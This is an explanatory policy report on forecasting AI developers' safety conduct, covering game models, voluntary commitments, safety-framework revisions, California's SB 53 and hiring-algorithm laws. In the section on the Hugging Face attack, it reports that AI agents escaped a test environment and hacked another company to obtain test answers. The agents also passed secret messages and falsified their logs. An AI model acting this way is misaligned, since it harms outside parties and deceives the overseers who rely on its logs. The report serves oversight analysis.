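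In Trager and Bova's model, a safety improvement increases total risk only under restrictive assumptions, so Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. The more pessimistic result for a single company assumes that the benefits of capability grow without limit, which *Notes on risk compensation* acknowledges is unrealistic. Forecasters therefore have better reason to expect companies to offset part of a safety improvement than to expect the improvement to increase total risk.

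One possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Showing this would require knowing what companies would have released without it.

### The dispute over car safety

The idea comes from a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman. American rules of 1966 required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no reduction. He concluded that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, so that the devices saved some car occupants but more pedestrians were killed and there were more non-fatal accidents.

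Other researchers challenged the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used unsuitable combined death rates and stand-ins for the causes of accidents. After changing the model, partly to allow for motorcycles, he found that regulation had reduced deaths and found no sign of riskier driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and found that drivers compensated little or not at all.

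Other studies found some offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, concluded that the engineering benefits were much larger than the offsetting change in driving. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile safety regulation*, found that offsetting was important but could not estimate it precisely. Peltzman, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept that drivers respond and dispute only how much.

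The size of the effect is still in dispute. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Estimates based on crash tests and police accident reports range from 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states before and after seat-belt laws find about 10%. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether belts change how often people crash.

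However, the gap between 10% and 50% doesn't measure risk compensation, because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts and less likely to have a serious accident. This makes belts look more effective in accident reports even if nobody changes how they drive. Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell by only 2%. They find it hard to name anything else that could have hidden a larger benefit, but smartphones are an obvious candidate.

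Even the lowest of these later estimates implies that seat belts save lives, so the evidence favours partial compensation over Peltzman's complete offset. Compensation also seems to vary with what people gain from taking risks. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR, American stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race. AI developers may likewise compensate more when a small lead in capability wins many customers.

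### How people behave in a race

In models of AI races, players usually weigh the risks and rewards correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually choose by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

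The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just played unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title. Being ahead made players significantly less likely to choose unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting with new participants.

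The participants were also individuals with modest sums at stake, not companies with boards and lawyers. Still, the experiment suggests that the size of a penalty alone is not enough to predict compliance. If developers behave similarly, credible evidence that a rival is following a rule could increase compliance more than a larger fine would.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. According to the paper, a slower pace is harder to sustain when the companies can't see each other's capabilities, presumably because neither can be sure that the other is holding back.

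Governments can also change a race by making computing power cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect on safety depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. In its model, subsidising careful developers does not always make AI safer. Subsidising the less safety-conscious company can even be better, because a more careful rival will sacrifice less safety to keep up.

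### Users who check

Users can also discipline developers by refusing unsafe products. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models many users and developers who meet repeatedly, using evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating the best one in advance.

Developers can make safe products, which cost more, or unsafe ones, for which they may pay a penalty. Some users always adopt the product, and some never do. Others check it every time and stop using it if it is unsafe. The remaining two kinds change how often they check. One begins to trust a developer after several safe rounds and then checks only occasionally. The other stops using the product after several unsafe rounds but occasionally checks whether it has improved. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, which makes trust measurable.

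In the main simulations, a developer gains 4 from each round in which someone uses its product. Safety costs 0.5 a round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. With users who always adopt, an unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round and a safe one makes 3.5. But a user who checks stops using an unsafe product after the first of ten rounds, which cuts the unsafe developer's average to 0.39 per round. If every user either always adopts or always checks, safety is more profitable when more than about 11% check.

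A small minority of users who check whether products are safe can therefore protect everyone, but each has a reason to stop checking. When nearly all products are safe, people who never check get the same benefit without the effort. As more people stop checking, unsafe products become profitable again.

The outcome depends on the cost of checking. When it was low, nearly all developers in the simulations became safe. At 0.5, an eighth of what a user gains from a safe product, developers alternated between safe and unsafe. At 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users then abandoned the technology. A low cost may only postpone the problem, because Bashir and colleagues' analysis shows that a market of safe developers and vigilant users is not stable, since users who always adopt still do slightly better than vigilant ones.

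Checking lasted better when users learned from their own trial and error, because they kept trying different strategies and a few were always checking. With frequent experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe when checking cost 2, half the benefit of a safe product.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both meaningful penalties and affordable checking. But their results show that once most people use safe products, a penalty above the cost of safety keeps developers making safe products even if nobody checks. The penalty cannot bring users back to a market they have already abandoned, because a developer with no customers has no reason to pay for safety. Checking matters most when the penalty is too low or when users still have to find out which products are safe.

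### Users who follow the news

Most people cannot test an AI system themselves, but they can read about it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether news coverage could get developers to build AI safely without any legal penalty. Users in the paper's game model have four strategies: always adopt the AI, never adopt it, pay for careful reporting and follow it, or follow free reporting that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

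Only careful reporting rewards safe developers. Safety pays if the share of users who follow it is greater than

c / (b(2q − 1))

where c is the extra cost of safety, b is what a developer gains from each user and q is the probability that a report is correct. With the main values of c = 0.1, b = 0.4 and q = 0.9, the share is 31%. If reports are right only 70% of the time, it rises to 63%. Below 62.5% accuracy, even an audience of everyone would not be enough.

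Users who rely on media reports need to be more numerous than users who check for themselves in Bashir and colleagues' model. This is partly because an unsafe developer in Bashir and colleagues' model loses a customer for nine more rounds, whereas each meeting in the media model is independent of the others. Some media reports are also wrong.

The model produces the same cycle, in which good reporting makes developers safer, people stop paying for it, unsafe products return, and reporting becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than 1.1 million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with only unsafe products and no users. Nobody knows which starting points are realistic, so this figure is not the probability that a real market would collapse. In simulations with a limited number of people who sometimes tried new strategies at random, the market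 could recover.

Publicity has changed companies' behaviour in practice. OpenAI's contracts once stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that it dropped those terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Anthropic's reversal on Fable 5's hidden limits is another example. But these cases do not confirm that companies change because readers leave. Anthropic gained business customers even as distrust of it grew online. Companies may respond to the fear of losing customers, or to pressure from staff, investors and officials, whom the model leaves out.

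Both models also include only harm to the user. Someone who sends spam with an AI tool has no reason to avoid the tool, since the harm falls on the people who receive the messages. Neither checking nor good reporting would make such users leave, so forecasts about harm to third parties have to rely on penalties or other pressure. And both models assume many developers who copy one another's successful strategies, whereas a handful of companies make the most capable AI systems and can plan ahead.

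### Observations that would test the predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A weak rule on specialists alone backfires | Developers do less safety work, specialists do more, and final products become less safe | Developers keep up their safety work although specialists could replace it |
| Floors on both companies can help both | Safety and both companies' profits rise after a joint rule | Either company loses money under floors that the model predicts would help both |
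| Developers spend safety gains on performance | After a cheaper safety method spreads, they release riskier functions sooner and accident rates barely fall | Accident rates fall as much as tests of the method predicted |
| A rival's unsafe conduct spreads | Companies shorten testing soon after a rival does | Testing times follow a company's own risks and penalties, whatever rivals do |
| Safety decays when users stop checking | Unsafe products return after a long period of little checking and low penalties | Products stay safe for years under those conditions |

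The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI may offer a test of backfiring. From December 2027, they will place duties mainly on the company that supplies the finished system. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which are lighter if the model is below the EU's compute threshold. The rules therefore come closest to a floor on the specialist alone when the specialist adapts one of these smaller models.

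Before the duties begin, researchers would need to record which safety tests and fixes developers supply with their models and how much specialists add. They could then compare models that European specialists use for high-risk purposes with similar models that they don't use for those purposes. If developers supplied less only for the first group, crowding out would be a likely explanation. To show backfiring, researchers would also have to test the finished products and find that they had become less safe.

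## Whether stated compliance changes conduct

In the game models, safety floors work because the regulator can see how safe a product is. Real regulators mostly see what companies write about themselves. A company can promise to let outsiders test its models, publish a testing policy and run every test, yet change nothing, because it would have run the same tests anyway. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

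| Claim about a company | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It made a promise | It signs a pledge to let outsiders test each model before release | The pledge |
| It published a policy | It puts its testing rules online | The policy |
| It did what it published | Outsiders test the next model before release | Test records, or confirmation from the testers |
| It did something it would not otherwise have done | Outsiders test a model that the company would have released without outside tests | An estimate of the counterfactual |

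A rule changes conduct only when companies do something they would not have done without it. Suppose a new rule requires ten companies to use outside testers. Six already did so, and nine do so afterwards. Compliance is 90%, but the rule changed the conduct of three companies at most. If two of those three would have started anyway because a large customer insisted, the rule changed the conduct of only one. Suppose another rule requires something that none of the ten did or planned to do, and four start doing it. That rule changed the conduct of four companies, even though compliance is only 40%.

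### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report what their models could and could not do. Nobody set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

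Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. They gave points only for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

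OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Of the eight commitments, only public reporting required companies to publish anything. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.) A company has a good reason to keep quiet about its defences, since a description could help a thief, but a company that kept strong defences secret would score the same as one that had none. Secrecy does not explain every zero, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of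 the three security points from general descriptions.

High scores can mislead too. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they made no models that generate either. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies do that to sell their products, so this is probably full compliance with no effect.

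The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the gap comes from which companies signed first, and we can infer little from it about the effect of signing.

Estimating the effect of signing would require a comparison group and a score from before July 2023, which researchers could reconstruct from archived web pages. Apple could serve as a control for the first signatories until it signed a year later, but developers that never signed would make a better control group than a single company. Even then, a larger rise in the signatories' scores would show only that they had published more. Researchers would have to examine the companies' internal practices to learn whether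 they had also tested more or protected their model weights better.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Outsiders can hold a company to a published promise only if they notice when the promise changes. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of these frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

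Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose or what follows from a test result. The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

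| The company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Named the commitment or general topic, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Left the change out | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to disclose 64% of the changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

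Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version replaced this commitment with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of changes. Companies also replaced nine files without updating their version numbers, and two of those replacements made material changes.

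Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all changes, so the frameworks did not clearly get weaker overall. By the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write accounts of the changes may be keener to describe what they have added.

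The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. The coders often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. On a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% when coded by two other Claude models, compared with 58% under Zhu's final codes. The broad result therefore does not depend on one set of judgements, although no other person has checked it.

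Zhu measured changes in documents. A company that weakens its wording may keep testing exactly as before, or it may be deleting a promise it never kept. A forecaster can treat a weaker commitment as a sign that the company wants more freedom, but needs other evidence to show that the company has used that freedom.

Some frameworks openly allow a developer to change its own requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company with such a clause can lower its safeguards and still comply fully with its framework, so predicting its conduct also requires predicting what its rivals will release. Anthropic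 loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained why at length, but Zhu found that the explanation left out 27 of the revision's 86 material changes.

### The first eleven months of SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

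Companies had already done much of the publishing before SB 53 took effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some may have done so because they expected the law, but others were keeping promises they had made in Seoul. The law is a more likely cause of Anthropic's separate compliance framework from December 2025. Zhu found that the framework's section on updates follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly.

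SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. In Zhu's data, companies failed to disclose 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed since. There is no sign in these data that the law helped, though eight revisions are too few to show that it made disclosure worse. A company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed, and Zhu recommends requiring such a list.

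When a law holds a company to whatever it has written, the company has a reason to write less or to write vaguely. The first public allegation of a breach involved vague wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, February 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. A court would have to decide what the framework required before it could enforce it.

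The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies keep their word when it is against their interests. OpenAI may have done so with its next model, Astra. Fortune (August 2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on Astra after the model reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The pause looks like a safety framework working as intended, but OpenAI was already under pressure over a serious security incident and might have paused anyway.

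### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computers to find the answers to the test. The incident was the most important test so far of the duty to report accidents under California's SB 53. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

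Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
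- The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The condition about catastrophe is still the hardest to meet. It also requires the developer to judge how dangerous an incident was before the state has any information about it, though a report is meant to supply that information.

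California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November over the attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims, and no penalty under SB 53 has become public.

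The complaint also includes OpenAI's own count of test incidents in which agents escaped its control, which International Business Times UK puts at more than 80. If the state read the law the same way for those incidents as for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have to report few or none of them. A forecaster who used SB 53 reports to estimate how often companies lose control of their models could have missed nearly all of these incidents.

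### What a count of reports can show

California has not published how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries until January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

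Developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or at another reasonable interval they choose (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about internal use developers must disclose. A few general sentences might therefore be enough to comply.

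When the first summary appears, a low number of incidents will be hard to interpret. Developers may have had few accidents, had accidents that fell outside the definition, hidden some, or failed to look for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess its risks less if the duty to report arises only when it does an assessment and no law sets a minimum for those assessments.

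The state could make incident counts more useful by also asking how much testing each developer did. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents from 10,000 test runs in one year and 5 from 2,000 the next. The count has halved, which looks like an improvement, but the rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.25%.

### What the 2027 rules and outside auditors will add

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers less time to report an incident than SB 53 does. But Arnold and Llerena note that the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define a reportable incident the same way SB 53 does. That definition is narrow, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable in New York either.

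The White House accord may produce better evidence, because the six companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company did what it published. It is harder to tell whether the company would have done it anyway, though an auditor could help by recording each company's existing practices when the audit begins. Reuters reported that the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

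How much an auditor learns also depends on what the company lets it examine. OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, according to Mission Local. Their report provided valuable evidence about the agents' behaviour but little about the company's.

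California may go further. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September how to require independent verification of safety frameworks and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, including independent testing throughout a model's development and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

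If California widens its definition of an incident, the number of reports will rise even if companies behave as before. The state could avoid a false alarm by also publishing how many incidents would have met the old definition.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has a longer record with this kind of rule. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75.

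For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The study therefore cannot show that more than 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Employers that do not use such software have nothing to post. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

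The compliance rate depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows:

| Share of the 391 employers using a covered tool | Employers that should have posted an audit | Share of those that did |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results could have decided that the law did not cover their tools and posted nothing. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require an employer to act if its audit finds a disparity. An employer can therefore publish evidence that its tool favours men and keep using it while complying fully with the law.

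DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reported that the New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. So even a posted audit was weak evidence that an employer had met the law's requirements.

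The city had relied largely on complaints, and it received two in two years. State auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, which sent only three to the right place. The main problem, however, is that applicants seldom know when software has rejected them, and better call handling would not have solved that. Complaints are therefore least likely to expose employers that disclose nothing. The comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble identifying violations by those employers.

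The law may still have changed behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. An employer that stops using the software posts no audit, so in the students' data it looks the same as one that hides its use of it. The count of 18 audits could therefore understate the law's effect and overstate how much job seekers learned from it.

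Nobody has counted the employers that stopped using hiring software. Researchers could estimate the number by comparing how software vendors' sales changed in New York and in other large American cities after July 2023. They would also need data on hiring, because the managers who took over from the software may have been more or less biased than the software.

### Authors who use AI to write papers

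Disclosure rules for individual users have an even weaker record. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, which usually required authors to disclose whether they had used AI to write a paper. AI use in writing grew rapidly, with no significant difference between journals with a policy and those without.

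He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. The compliance rate is higher, because authors who did not use AI had nothing to disclose. If one paper in ten involved AI, about 7,500 should have disclosed it, and roughly 1% of those did. The search would miss authors who told only the editor. But if the 76 were even half of the papers that used AI, only about one paper in 500 would have used it, which is hard to believe given the growth that He and Bu found.

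The comparison between journals is weaker evidence against the policies than it seems. Most of the policies allow AI use as long as authors disclose it, so an author can comply and still use AI as much as before. Authors also often finish a paper before choosing a journal, and may send it to several in turn, so one journal's policy has little chance to affect how they write. Authors who have encountered a disclosure rule at one journal may also disclose AI use at journals that don't require it.

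The low disclosure rate is the more serious failure, since most of the policies call for disclosure. Authors who admit to using AI risk a more sceptical reviewer, while those who say nothing risk little because editors can rarely prove that a particular paper contains AI-written text. A journal could test whether a direct question works better than a rule on its website by randomly selecting authors to answer a yes-or-no question about AI use when they submit. A higher disclosure rate in that group would be an effect of the question, but the journal would still need independent evidence of how the papers were written to check the answers.

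## Forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

A performative forecast is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a journal announces that it expects 80% of authors who used AI to disclose it. Some authors may then disclose their use because they think most others will, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling by moving the disclosure rate towards 80%. But the forecast could also be self-negating, if the editors conclude from it that authors are honest and stop asking them, causing disclosure to fall.

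*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and they fill it.

A performative forecast can turn out right or wrong, so accuracy alone doesn't identify one. Here are four possible results of the journal's 80% forecast:

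| | Disclosure if the forecast stays secret | Disclosure if the journal publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no effect | 80% | 80% |
| Merely wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Self-fulfilling | 60% | 80% |
| Self-negating | 80% | 60% |

Once the journal has published its forecast, it can observe only the last column. A rate of 60% may mean that the forecaster misjudged the authors, or that the forecaster judged them correctly and publication then changed their behaviour. The effect of the forecast is the difference between the two columns, which can't be measured directly because one column is always counterfactual.

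### The Lucas critique

A forecast about a new rule can also fail because the rule itself changes behaviour, even if nobody reads the forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticised how governments used economic models. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms behaved, then assumed the same behaviour when they simulated a new policy. Lucas objected that people choose how to behave partly according to the policy they expect, so changing the policy also changes the relationships in the model.

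One of his examples concerns inflation and output. When prices rise faster than expected, sellers partly mistake the general rise for higher demand for their own goods, and they produce more. In simplified form,

output above trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation is 3%, output is 0.5% above trend. An economist who fitted a line to those years would forecast that 6% inflation raises output to 2% above trend. But if the government adopts 6% as a lasting policy and people know it, they expect 6% and output stays at trend. The line fits the old data, but it can't be used to judge the new policy because it assumes people still expect 2%.

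Lucas added that a good record of short-term forecasts doesn't refute the objection. Forecasters of the time adjusted their equations whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low. These adjustments kept their forecasts close to actual outcomes from one quarter to the next but didn't help them predict how people would respond to a different policy.

A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI developers by fitting a model to the years of voluntary commitments. Suppose large companies made more specific safety promises than small ones in those years, and the forecaster uses this pattern to predict what large companies will write under California's SB 53. During the voluntary years, a specific promise might have brought a company goodwill worth 3 units, against an expected cost of 1 unit in embarrassment if it broke the promise. If the fines under SB 53 raise the expected cost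 to 4, the company will write something vaguer, though neither its size nor its aims have changed. (The framework revisions that Zhu studied are too few to show whether this has happened.)

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. A company may have refused outside testing when it was voluntary because its rivals were not paying for it either. If a law requires all of them to pay, agreeing no longer puts the company at a disadvantage, and a forecast based on its earlier refusal will underestimate how likely it is to agree.

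People's response to a measure also depends on how long they expect it to last. Lucas pointed out that households respond differently to a tax surcharge if the government says it is temporary, because a temporary surcharge hardly changes their long-run income. A software company that expects a suspended model back soon may likewise wait for it. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so how customers responded to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent ban.

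Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule. He thought this was feasible only for rules that people know and understand, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". By that standard, developers' responses to New York's RAISE Act, whose terms they can read in advance, should be easier to forecast than Anthropic's response to the sudden order of June 2026. The remedy also needs data from several rules, but AI has few so far, and they all apply to largely the same companies.

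*Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) reports that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found this remedy open to the Lucas critique too. One difficulty is that developers who thought a stricter law possible were already partly responding to that possibility under the old law. Some econometricians have also found little evidence of the Lucas critique in real data, and blame failed forecasts on other sudden changes in the economy. The critique is therefore a reason to check whether an old pattern depends on the old rule, but not to discard every old pattern. The computing power a safety test needs, for example, doesn't depend on whether the test is compulsory.

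### Whether a correct public forecast can exist

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. If a forecaster publishes a number, people react and make it wrong. If the forecaster allows for that reaction and publishes a corrected number, people react to the correction, and so on without end.

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. The main condition in both papers is continuity, meaning a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome.

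The argument is short when the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, such as the share of companies that comply with a law. Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the compliance that follows. A correct forecast is one for which

R(f) = f

Actual compliance can't be lower than a published forecast of 0 or higher than a published forecast of 1. So if compliance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some point.

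If a small change in a forecast can make behaviour jump, there may be no correct forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple mathematical example that is easily adapted to compliance. Suppose a legislature pays for inspectors only if forecast compliance is below 50%, and that every company complies if there are inspectors but none does otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then leads to full compliance, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to none.

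Jumps like this are plausible in AI governance, where a vote passes or fails and a single official can suspend a model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors think the continuity condition rarely fits social reactions. Small numbers cause a related problem. If a rule covers six companies, compliance can be 33% or 50% but not 40%, so the forecaster has to predict an average or a probability instead of the exact share.

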